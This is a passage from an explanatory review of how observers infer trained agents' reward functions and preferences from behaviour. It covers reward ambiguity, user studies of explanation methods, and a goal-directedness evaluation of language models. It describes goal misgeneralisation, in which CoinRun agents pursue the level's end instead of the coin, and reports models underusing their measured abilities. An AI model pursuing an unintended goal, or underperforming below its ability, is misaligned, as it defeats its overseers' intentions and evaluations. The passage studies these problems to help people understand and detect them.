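The first row has an odd implication for the ability filter, which already requires the agents' Q-values and the transition function. Someone with accurate versions of both doesn't need behaviour to infer the average reward for an action, because

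average reward = Q(s, a) − γ·(average value of the next state)

If slowing down has a Q-value of 604, the next state is worth 620 on average and γ is 0.99, the reward for that step is 604 − 613.8 = −9.8. Both values are estimates, and an error of ten points in either would change the result by more than the size of the reward itself. The result is also a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the −9.8 came from closeness, speed or heading.

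We can use the classification to test an explanation, because evidence supports a claim about an agent's reward only if the claim is true of every reward function consistent with that evidence. The claim "In this state, the car rates slowing down above speeding up" stays true under shaping, scaling and redistribution. Redistribution can make the claim "The car has a heavy penalty for crashing" false, so even perfect Q-values from one environment may not support it.

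### When the agent may plan badly

So far the observer has known how the car turns its reward into driving. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R, where p(R) is the policy. The observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. For the cautious merging car, four of them are:

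| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | Penalises closeness to the other vehicle |
| Minimises total reward | Rewards closeness to the other vehicle |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Gives 1 point for whatever the cautious car does in each state, and 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and drives cautiously | Zero everywhere |

Any reward function fits the car's driving, because one can pair it with a planner that produces the same driving whatever the reward. Observing more driving doesn't help identify the reward, since all four planner-reward pairs predict the same actions in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy one adopts on the car owner's behalf, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

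Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the first pair, although most people would choose it as the simplest explanation and dismiss the last three as contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits also produces the policy in one short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two pairs consist of little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. Adding two minus signs turns the first pair into the second, so those two are about equally complex.

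They argue that, for people, the sensible pair is probably more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to specify how biased a person is in every situation, including details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this claim with examples and call it a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

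The conjecture seems weaker for trained agents. A merging car's policy comes from a short training program, a reward formula with a few weights, and some random numbers. Together these may well be the shortest description of the policy, so the true pair wouldn't be at a disadvantage. However, the same program can also produce the contrived pairs with a few extra lines, and the pair with reversed signs is still as simple as the true one. A developer can exclude these pairs because she knows that the program maximises reward, but someone who sees only the finished car has to assume this.

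### False beliefs and impatience

The contrived planners, such as one that minimises its reward, are useful for proofs but unlikely in a real car. More ordinary differences in planning cause the same problem. Suppose that merging in front takes 20 steps and has a 10% risk of a crash, while merging behind takes 40 steps and is safe. Four cars each earn 1,000 points for merging and differ only in the ways shown.

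| Car | Crash penalty | Crash risk it expects | Discount factor | Value of merging in front | Value of merging behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 10% | 0.99 | 654 | **669** |
| Lower penalty | 500 | 10% | 0.99 | **695** | 669 |
| False belief | 1,000 | 5% | 0.99 | **736** | 669 |
| Steeper discounting | 1,000 | 10% | 0.98 | **534** | 446 |

The last three cars all merge in front, but only one of them has a different reward for crashing. The car with the false belief has the same objective as the baseline car and pursues it less well. The car with steeper discounting is harder to classify because one could call its impatience a preference, even though it has the same objectives with the same weights as the baseline car.

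The ability filter would probably pass the disagreement between the baseline car and the car with the false belief. The cars value the disagreement state at 669 and 736, a gap of 0.03 as a fraction of the range from −1,000 to 1,000. Ten steps later, they value their outcomes at about 740 and 814, a gap of 0.04. Each car also values its preferred manoeuvre clearly above the other, by 15 and 67 points, so both should meet the confidence condition unless a third action scores nearly as well. The program would then explain a difference caused by a false belief as a preference for speed.

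One response is to infer the planner along with the reward. Evans and colleagues (2015), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, look for particular biases while estimating what a person wants, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting (discounting the near future especially steeply). This works better than treating every poor choice as random noise, which makes a repeated mistake look like a preference. But the method can find only the biases that its designers included.

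### What a difference between two agents adds

Comparing two cars rules out some of these possibilities that a single car's behaviour leaves open, because what the cars share can't explain why they behave differently. If they have the same discount factor and the same beliefs about crashes, both plan perfectly, and each strictly favours its own manoeuvre, their reward functions can't have the same best actions.

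The condition that each car strictly favours its own manoeuvre matters because cars with the same reward can choose differently when actions are tied. The identically rewarded merging cars presumably did this.

The conclusion is also less specific than it may look. Suppose that falling back reduces total closeness by 3 units and total progress by 2, and that nothing else differs between the manoeuvres. A car with a closeness penalty c and a progress weight p falls back if 3c > 2p. If car A falls back and car B doesn't, we know that

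c/p is above 2/3 for A and below 2/3 for B

Agent A may have a higher penalty for closeness, a lower weight on progress, or both. "A prefers distance, compared with B" and "B prefers progress, compared with A" describe the same evidence, but a reader could easily mistake them for separate findings. With five features instead of two, a single disagreement is even weaker evidence of which weight differs.

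Knowing that the two cars share a planner also doesn't tell us which way their rewards differ. If both cars minimised their rewards, the car that kept its distance would be the one whose reward favours closeness more strongly relative to progress. Comparing the cars can't rule this out, because both would be reversed in the same way.

The comparison also does not show which objectives are final and which are only means. A car might keep its distance because its reward penalises closeness, or because its reward penalises crashes, which distance helps to avoid. Klassen's slides contain an example of this ambiguity, in which an agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before it reaches a goal and loses 1 point per step. Ng and colleagues also tested a shaped version, in which the potential depends on the number of flags collected. If the direct route takes about 40 steps, each flag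 raises the potential by 8.

Someone who read the shaped reward might conclude that the agent wants flags, while someone who read the original would see the flags as stops on the way. Both rewards have the same optimal policies, so the agent's behaviour can't show which reading is right.

### What agreement between two agents leaves open

Two cars can always act the same way and still have different rewards, as the merging cars with progress weights of 0 and 1 did. It is more troubling that two agents could act the same way throughout training and then act differently in a new situation.

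*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it and continued to the end. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skills, but they behaved as though their goal was to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation.

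An agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the end of the level would take the same actions in every training level, so DISAGREEMENTS would have no clips to show and the ability filter would have no disagreements to classify. The designer's reward doesn't distinguish the agents either, because both receive it for reaching the coin. Only levels with the coin in a different place can distinguish them.

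The transfer result by Skalse and colleagues shows how little the original environment may constrain behaviour in a new one. A reward function can produce the same Q-values as the true one in the original environment and still assign any average reward in the new one to each state-action pair whose consequences differ between the two. The result, like redistribution, relies on rewards that depend on the next state.

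The earlier example of redistribution shows how this happens. Suppose rain raises the crash risk of merging in front from 10% to 30%, and waiting is worth 500 points. On a dry road, the merge is worth 800 points under both reward functions, so both cars merge. On a wet road, the merge is worth only 400 to the car with rewards of 1,000 and −1,000, so it waits, while the car with rewards of 900 and −100 still merges because the merge is worth 600 to it.

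### Changing the environment or the discount factor

The rain example also suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity. Suppose that an observer can set the crash risk q, while merging is worth 1,000 points and waiting 500. A car with a crash penalty L merges in front as long as

1,000·(1 − q) − L·q > 500

so it stops doing so at q = 500 / (1,000 + L). If it stops at a risk of 25%, its penalty is 1,000 points, and if it stops at about 45%, its penalty is 100. Economists measure people's attitudes in a similar way, by offering them gambles with different odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between gambles over whole trajectories reveal the reward function up to scaling, changes in unreachable situations, and shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

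According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that observing an agent's optimal policies across environments with every possible set of transition probabilities reveals its reward, except for an added constant and a positive multiplier. Behaviour cannot reveal these because neither affects which behaviour is best.

However, new environments can't reveal shaping if the reward is allowed to depend on the next state, because shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Changing the discount factor can reveal it. If the designer built the shaping for a discount factor γ₁ and the agent now uses γ₂, the agent in effect receives an extra

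(γ₁ − γ₂)·Φ(s′)

at each step, on top of shaping that is correct for γ₂. Suppose that being behind the other vehicle has a potential of 300, that all other states have zero, and that the car spends ten steps behind before it merges. With both discount factors at 0.99, the extra rewards cancel out. If the car's discount factor falls to 0.9, they add up to about 176 points, which could easily persuade it to merge behind when it would otherwise merge in front.

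Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for agents whose choices follow a softmax rule, the reward can be recovered up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments, provided the reward stays the same.

These results assume that the agent plans well in each environment, which trained agents may not do. A merging car trained only on dry roads doesn't make a new plan when it rains. If it still merges in front at a crash risk of 30%, it may have a low crash penalty, or it may not have learned that wet roads are dangerous. One could retrain it in the rain, but that requires the reward function one is trying to infer. Similarly, the CoinRun agents may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or they may have learned to move right without any goal.

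Irrational planners are a further obstacle. The car that minimises a reversed reward makes the same choices as the ordinary car in every environment, so we cannot tell them apart however many environments we observe them in.

### Measuring beliefs and costs separately

Knowing each car's reward function makes it easier to detect false beliefs by comparing the returns a car predicts with those it receives. The car that expects a 5% crash risk predicts 736 points for merging in front, but the true risk is 10%, so it will average 654. Over 1,000 merges, the standard error of that average is about 16 points, so a shortfall of 82 would be easy to detect. The car with the lower crash penalty should receive the 695 points it predicts. This test distinguishes the false belief from the difference in reward without comparing Q-values between cars.

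The test doesn't detect every difference in ability. A car that has never learned to merge in front might still accurately predict the results of its own slow driving. To find out whether it lacks the skill or the inclination, one could copy the car, reward the copy only for merging in front, and see how much training it needs. A copy that learns almost at once probably had most of the skill already, though the extra training may also have taught the skill.

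People face the same problem when they try to understand each other, and psychologists have studied how they deal with it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that people assume others choose whatever gives them the greatest reward after subtracting the cost of getting it:

utility = reward − cost

If someone takes a nearby apple instead of a distant orange, we learn little about which fruit she likes better, because the apple was also easier to get. If she walks past the apple to fetch the orange, she must like the orange enough to justify the walk. Effort also depends on the person. A steep path is harder for a poor climber, so avoiding it doesn't show that she dislikes the view at the top.

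This reasoning also applies to the merging cars. A clumsy driver is more likely to crash when merging in front, so its decision to merge behind is weak evidence that its reward favours caution. A car's choice is most informative when both manoeuvres are equally easy for it, or when it chooses the harder one. None of the methods for comparing agents selects situations this way, although it would be fairly simple in a simulator, for example by widening the gap in front until the car can merge there reliably.

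The calculus works only if the other person is weighing rewards against costs. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as reasonable behaviour that one can't learn from observation alone. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. But the agreement is incomplete. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two people who watch the same car drop back may therefore disagree about whether it is cautious or incompetent, even if neither has overlooked anything in its driving.

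## Whether people read preferences correctly from these explanations

Even an accurate explanation can mislead its readers. Researchers have tested how people interpret explanations of agents. They set the agents' rewards themselves, so they could mark each answer as right or wrong. The participants were mostly online workers rather than experts, and the agents drove simulated cars or moved through simple games.

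Some participants in the experiments had to judge what an agent cares about, which is the skill that matters here. Others had to pick the better of two agents, predict an agent's next action, or choose the explanation they liked best. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, someone may correctly predict that a car will slow down without knowing whether it is avoiding a crash or making room to change lanes.

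### Judging priorities from reward bars

Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition, which displays the Q-value of each reward component as a bar. They recruited 164 people to judge highway drivers and another 164 to judge Pacman agents. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, which left 127 in the highway group and 159 in the Pacman group.

Each participant saw one of four displays. Two showed situations that HIGHLIGHTS picked as important, and two showed a random sample of the agent's play. One display of each kind used short videos, and the other used still images with reward bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-most lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised, or that it cared about both equally. Random guessing among these three answers would be right a third of the time.

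Reward bars significantly improved participants' answers in both environments (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway, and below 0.001 for Pacman). Participants who saw bars did better even though they saw no movement, and therefore less of the agent's behaviour. Using HIGHLIGHTS to pick the situations helped only with the Pacman videos.

Some agents were harder to read than these averages suggest. One driver earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. The share of correct answers about this driver was 0.55 with bars and HIGHLIGHTS situations, 0.44 with bars and random situations, 0.26 with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 0.18 with random videos. Septon and colleagues suggest that bars and HIGHLIGHTS work best together when an agent's preferences are close. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for 0.55 and 0.44 overlap widely (0.41 to 0.69 and 0.34 to 0.54),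 and the two displays with bars did not differ significantly across all agents.

The low scores for videos are easier to understand. A fast car that can change lanes without slowing down collects both rewards at once, so its driving doesn't show which reward is larger.

Participants found one of the Pacman agents harder still. Its designers had multiplied the reward for eating a ghost by 10 and the reward for a normal pill by 0.1, so a ghost was worth at least 200 points and a pill 0.1. Yet no group identified ghosts as the higher priority more than 31% of the time, slightly below chance. Septon and colleagues explain that the agent's Q-values for ghosts and normal pills were close. If those Q-values reflect the same weights, the agent must have expected to eat very few ghosts, since a hundred pills would be worth 10 points, the same as a one-in-twenty chance of eating a 200-point ghost.

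The agent's reward strongly favoured ghosts, but the preference looked weak because the agent expected little chance of catching any. A participant who correctly read the two bars as nearly equal would therefore have given the wrong answer.

### What counts as the right answer

For some agents, the right answer is unclear. One Pacman agent had equal weights on all the components but mainly pursued the plentiful normal pills, so at least three rankings of its preferences are defensible.

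| Basis for the ranking | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Weights on the components | All equal |
| Reward for a single item | Ghost (20 or more), power pill (5), normal pill (1) |
| Q-values and observed play | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |

Septon and colleagues used the last ranking as the answer key. But their instructions told participants that agents "might give different weights to the different components", for example by caring more about normal pills. A participant who took this literally and somehow worked out the weights would have answered that the agent cared about everything equally, and the researchers would have marked this wrong.

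Basing the answer key on Q-values also favours reward bars over videos, because the bars displayed the same kind of values. The experiment therefore partly measured whether people can find the tallest bar in a chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task. This objection applies less to the highway results, since the drivers' preferences there followed the sizes of their rewards.

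Behaviour can also mislead when an agent pursues one thing only to get another. Pacman can eat ghosts only after eating a power pill, so an agent that wants ghosts has to fetch power pills first. Yet according to the answer key, the agent with the large reward for ghosts cared least about power pills. One participant judged a different agent, which did favour power pills, by noticing that it would go for one, eat it and turn around. The same reasoning could easily fail for an agent that eats power pills to chase ghosts.

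A better test might make the rewards conflict. One could put a ghost at one end of a corridor and a row of normal pills at the other, ask participants which way the agent will go, and then run the agent to find out. Changing the number of pills would show how many the agent treats as equal to a ghost. The correct answers would then come from the agent's choices, and participants could not read them directly from a bar.

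### Adding the alternative action

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people judge an agent's preferences better when they also see what would have happened if it had acted differently. They applied COViz, which plays out an agent's best and second-best actions in one video, to their three highway drivers. Participants saw four situations for each driver and then answered questions about which of two rewards it preferred.

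In study 1, 115 participants each saw one type of display for all three drivers. In study 2, 49 participants each saw a different display for each driver, so they could compare the displays. The table gives the average share of correct answers and the average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Display | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 | Satisfaction, study 1 | Satisfaction, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
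| Summary without further explanation | 0.31 | not used | 5.40 | not used |
| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.90 | 5.16 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 5.04 |

Participants did significantly better with the combined display than with each of the others in both studies. In study 2 they always saw it last, so practice could have contributed to their scores, but study 1 did not have this problem and produced almost the same result. Neither study found a significant difference between videos alone and bars alone. Amitai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2019), in which participants understood a game-playing agent significantly better than a control group only if they saw both reward bars and saliency maps (images that highlight what an agent attends to).

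Amitai and colleagues write that videos alone and bars alone both led to "better-than-random" performance. That depends on which answers participants could choose. The sample question in their paper names two rewards. If participants had to choose one of them, guessing would score 0.50, and scores with both displays were below that. If they could also answer "both the same", as in Septon and colleagues' survey, uniform guessing would score 0.33, and scores with both displays were somewhat above that. But none of the three drivers valued two rewards equally, so "both the same" would never have been right, and a participant who ignored it and guessed between the other two answers would still have scored 0.50. It seems safest to rely on the differences between displays, which don't depend on the guessing rate.

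The combined display may have had an advantage besides the video. The paper describes the bars-only graph as showing the values for the chosen action, and the graph in the combined display as showing the values for both actions. If that description is accurate, only participants with the combined display could see how the components differed between the actions.

In the earlier example of the merging car, lane had the highest component value for slowing down, so someone who saw only those bars would probably say that the car cares most about its lane. Only a comparison with the bars for speeding up shows that it slowed down for safety. A fifth group, with bars for both actions and no video, would show how much of the improvement came from the contrast between the bars.

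The combined display helped most with the first driver. Amitai and colleagues describe this driver as tricky because its strongest preference was for changing lanes and its second strongest was for the right-most lane, and the two are correlated. But their table of rewards gives it 8 points for the right-most lane and only 3 for changing lanes. The description fits the third driver, which gets 8 for changing lanes and 5 for the right-most lane. Either the description or the table is presumably mislabelled, so it is hard to say which kind of preference the combined display helped with most.

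Some of the improvement may also depend on which situations people see. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly sampled situations, all three explanations were useful in the informative ones and did not differ significantly. In less informative situations, only the combination did better than what they call a coin toss.

### Comparing the preferences of two agents

The questions so far concerned one agent at a time. Amitai and Amir came closer to testing statements such as "agent A prefers this, compared with agent B". They showed 45 people two pairs of highway drivers and asked which driver in each pair had more of a given trait. The correct answers came from the drivers' reward functions. Every participant used both the joint videos from DISAGREEMENTS and the separate videos from HIGHLIGHTS.

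The results were mixed. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for the pair in which one driver was rewarded for keeping its distance and the other for driving fast in the right-most lane (p = 0.014). However, Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to chance. All five HIGHLIGHTS clips of the driver that kept its distance showed it in the right-most lane, so viewers had good reason to think it preferred that lane.

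For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). One driver's reward favoured high speed and a large distance to the vehicle in front. In some clips its lane was empty, so it drove faster than the other driver and looked less concerned about distance. A driver with this reward should look for an empty lane, but viewers apparently mistook the result of its preference for distance for a preference for speed.

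These accidents also show a limit of the statistics. Everyone who saw a given summary saw the same five clips, so recruiting more people would measure more precisely how people interpret those clips, but not how well the method works with other clips. Septon and colleagues partly guarded against this by making ten random summaries for the highway and five for Pacman. An experiment on DISAGREEMENTS would need many summaries of the same drivers, from separate runs of the simulator.

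Participants in these experiments were never asked whether a difference came from preference or ability. The questions assumed that each agent cared about something, and participants could not answer that an agent drove badly. We therefore don't know whether people would mistake a lack of skill for a preference, which the ability filter is meant to prevent.

### Picking the better agent

In another experiment, Amitai and Amir asked 74 people which of two Frogger agents played better. Participants who saw DISAGREEMENTS videos were significantly more likely to choose the better agent than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos, for all three pairs of agents (p = 0.018 for the closest pair and below 0.0001 for the other two).

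The comments help explain why. Some viewers of the separate videos thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs. Without seeing what the other agent would have done there, they couldn't tell whether the jumping was a mistake or a sensible way to wait.

DISAGREEMENTS thus helped more clearly with differences in skill than with differences in preference. This fits the way it ranks clips, which is better suited to identifying the weaker player than to showing what two good players prefer. The two experiments also used different games and designs, so the ranking may not be the only reason.

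Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied a related decision, in which users judge whether an update based on their corrections improved an agent. The agent moved around a grid, and participants knew how it would be scored: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. In each of five rounds, they watched the agent and corrected its actions. The program then proposed a new policy from a set pre-trained with different reward weights, choosing the one that agreed best with the corrections so far.

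Such an update can match every correction and still perform worse elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues kept 280 of 308 participants and divided them into four groups. A control group received each update automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update. One group saw the board on which they had given corrections, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.

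In the control group, 65% of the updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, so a person who accepted every update would usually be right. The harmful updates are therefore a better test of whether people understood the agent's preferences. Participants who saw a salient contrast judged 72.7% of these updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board again. The same-board group accepted the other 58%, although the researchers had warned them that updates could make the agent worse. The two groups differed little on updates that improved the average score.

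Seeing the same board again probably misled people because the new policy was chosen to agree with corrections made there. It was still the better choice for judging only whether the agent had improved on that board. For helpful updates, it led to 89.8% correct answers, compared with 77.7% for a salient contrast.

The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of some of these results. Solomon and colleagues compared groups with the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic cannot exceed the number of possible pairs between the two groups. With 62 and 73 participants, the limit is 62 × 73 = 4,526, but the reported statistic for their overall comparison is 24,771. They must have counted individual decisions, up to five per person, as though each came from a different person. The gap of 31 percentage points on harmful updates might well remain significant under a stricter test, but the smaller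 differences are less certain.

A salient contrast can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on an eighteenth. It improves the average by about 0.4 points, but a viewer shown only the board with the largest difference would see the loss and reject the update.

More importantly for preferences, finding the most salient board requires a score that everyone accepts. A passenger choosing between a cautious car and a fast one may have no such score, and the situation chosen for the explanation would then depend on whose weights the program used. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen contrast helps people recognise a decline in performance, but participants did not have to infer what either policy was pursuing.

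### Predicting what an agent will do

The least favourable result for contrastive explanations comes from a task in which Narayanan and colleagues asked people to predict what an agent would do at a marked position in a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) whose branches ended in actions. A contrastive explanation was a similar tree, but some branches ended in "same as Alice". Alice was another player, and participants had memorised her simple policy.

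The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people because they failed the practice questions twice. The other 51 answered four questions with each type of explanation. Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten.

| Size of complete tree | Size of contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster | Significantly easier, as rated by participants |
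|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Neither | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Contrastive explanations did not significantly outperform complete ones on any measure, even when they were half the size. (For the speed difference with two large trees, the paper's text gives a p-value of 0.007 and its appendix gives 0.00007. The appendix must be right, because only that value fits the reported t of −4.33.)

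Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have slowed people down. Halfway through, 98% of participants answered a question about the policy correctly, so they had not forgotten it. The appendix lists a test of the "contrast reference impact", which presumably compares questions that ended in "same as Alice" with questions that ended in an action. The test found no significant difference (p = 0.60). If this reading of the label is right, looking up Alice's action was not the main reason participants were slower, and having to allow for two kinds of answer may have slowed them instead.

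This result contradicts the experiments with COViz and DISAGREEMENTS less directly than it may seem to, because their participants saw both alternatives on the screen and didn't have to remember either. Narayanan and colleagues' participants had to recall a foil they had just learned, and the trees were small enough that leaving out part of the policy saved little reading. A contrast might save much more effort if the policy were too large to fit on a screen, or if people had known the foil for years.

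Predicting an action is also a different task from finding what distinguishes two agents. It requires the whole rule for that position, including the parts that the agent shares with Alice, which someone comparing the two could ignore. The maze policies had no reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how well people infer objectives. It does suggest that a contrastive format has drawbacks and doesn't automatically help.

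Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried a different kind of foil, a mistake that earlier learners had often made. In one game, a robot taxi had to deliver a package while avoiding mud, and every action carried a penalty. If the taxi goes two steps out of its way to avoid a muddy square, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is larger than the penalty for two steps. Many earlier learners had underestimated the mud penalty and predicted that the taxi would drive straight through.

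The 39 participants watched the taxi and another robot, then practised by predicting routes. One group only predicted, another also explained its predictions, and a third also saw a typical wrong route and had to explain and correct it. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct routes on a test straight afterwards (p = 0.53) or on one taken a day or so later by the 30 people who returned (p = 0.87).

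Narayan nevertheless suggests that explaining and correcting routes improved people's memory of the policy, because the groups given explanations or corrections improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.59 for correct routes), and with only eight to twelve people per group at the second test, it could easily be chance. The experiment also cannot show whether contrast helps in general, because even the control group learned partly from contrasts. All three groups saw the robot's route next to their own whenever they made a mistake.

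Narayan classified the reasoning of the 25 people who had to explain their answers in writing. Fifteen of them argued mostly from costs and trade-offs, and only two mainly copied what they had seen before. The 15 also predicted more routes correctly than most of the others. Thinking about rewards may have helped them, or people who are good at such puzzles may tend to think that way. In either case, many people seem to look for an agent's objective even when the task only requires them to predict its behaviour. They may do the same with a contrastive explanation that was only meant to describe behaviour.

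### Liking an explanation

In a pilot survey by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people compared pairs of explanations of an agent crossing a grid and chose the one that helped them more. They favoured explanations of the agent's whole strategy over those of a single action, and explanations with plenty of information over those with little. The grid was so simple that the best next step was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless. Some of the explanations were contrastive and others listed all the consequences, but the published results don't compare the two. The survey also didn't test whether people understood the agent.

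Satisfaction was a poor indicator of accuracy in the studies that measured both. In study 1 of COViz, participants who saw only a summary gave the highest average satisfaction rating and the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Confidence was also a poor indicator. People who saw only COViz videos rated their confidence at 4.04 out of 5 and were right 42% of the time, while those who saw the combined display rated theirs at 4.03 and were right 64% of the time.

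Septon and colleagues found much the same with Pacman. Average satisfaction was between 5.34 and 5.39 for HIGHLIGHTS videos and for both displays with reward bars, even though the bars led to significantly more correct answers than the videos. Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall satisfaction between their groups. People who saw the same board again agreed more strongly that the demonstration had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55 for a salient contrast). They may well have been right, but the demonstration did not help them reject harmful updates.

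One possible reason is that people like explanations that agree with what they already think. In her pilot tests, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed their beliefs. People could therefore give a lower rating to an explanation that corrects their mistaken view of an agent.

Effort probably matters too. In study 2 of COViz, 57% of participants ranked the videos alone first and 53% ranked the combined display last, with one calling it "too confusing". But the same participants were right 63% of the time with the combined display and only 40% of the time with the videos, so a designer who followed their ranking would have chosen the less accurate option.

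## Comparing the preferences of language models

In the experiments with human readers, researchers could mark every answer because they had set the agents' rewards. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial language model, a program that learns to continue text and is then trained further to make its responses helpful and safe. That further training often uses rewards, but companies seldom publish them. Users see only the text that the model writes, so they also lack the Q-values needed for the filter that Gajcin and colleagues applied to merging cars.

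Putting two agents in the same state is easier when they are language models, because a model's state is the text it has received so far. An observer can send both models the same prompt, repeat it hundreds of times, or change a single word. But the models also respond to the wording. If a choice reverses when she rephrases the question, it is unclear which version shows the preference, or whether there is a stable preference at all.

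Ability is also harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that gives a rough answer may put little weight on accuracy or may be unable to do better, and the answer looks the same in both cases.

### Measuring ability on subtasks

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define a model's goal-directedness as the extent to which it applies its abilities to a given goal. They measure the model's ability separately, then assess how much of it the model uses.

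The tasks take place in a text-based world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every reading contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm.

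To estimate how tall a tower the model could build, Everitt and colleagues do the following:

1. They ask the model to estimate the height of one block, with nothing else to do, and record its error. They repeat this with other blocks.
2. They take the blocks from a tower task and add one of the recorded errors, chosen at random, to each true height.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and note the true height of that tower.
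4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and average the heights.

The model's score is

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full ability − random return)

where the return is the height of the tower and the random return comes from picking blocks at random. A score of 1 means that the model used all of its measured ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means that the subtasks underestimated its ability.

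Suppose three blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm tall. The tallest two-block tower is 17 cm, and a random one averages 16 cm. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average random tower | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Average tower at full ability | 16.8 cm | 16.4 cm |
| Average tower actually built | 16.4 cm | 16.4 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The towers are equally tall, so comparing only the results would show no difference, but A used half of its measured ability and B used all of it. The score also avoids a weakness of the confidence condition for merging cars, because it doesn't depend on the units of the return. Measuring the towers in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies every term by ten and leaves the score unchanged. The score becomes unreliable when all the blocks are nearly the same height, because full ability then barely beats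 chance and the formula divides by a very small number.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most of them did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with scores near enough to 1 that they may have done so. The models consistently measured each block fewer times when the measurement was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement anyway.

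Other tasks required the models to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers that someone else had specified. When they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than the other models, so they received lower scores for goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general disposition, although every task involved stacking blocks.

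Models often do worse when a prompt is long, and the full tasks involve more text than the subtasks. To check this explanation, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Nor does a failure to see how the steps fit together, since the models nearly always chose a sensible approach. (In three of the four tasks, they first needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.)

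A low score doesn't show what the model favours instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish tasks promptly. A model that stops measuring after one reading might therefore be trading accuracy for brevity. Because the score measures only how far the model pursues the goal in the prompt, this trade-off would appear as a lack of goal-directedness. One could test for it by giving the model the same task under different length limits.

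A model's behaviour also depends on how the prompt is worded. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measured ability would allow. A fair comparison of two models would have to include several such prompts, because one model may respond more to encouragement than the other.

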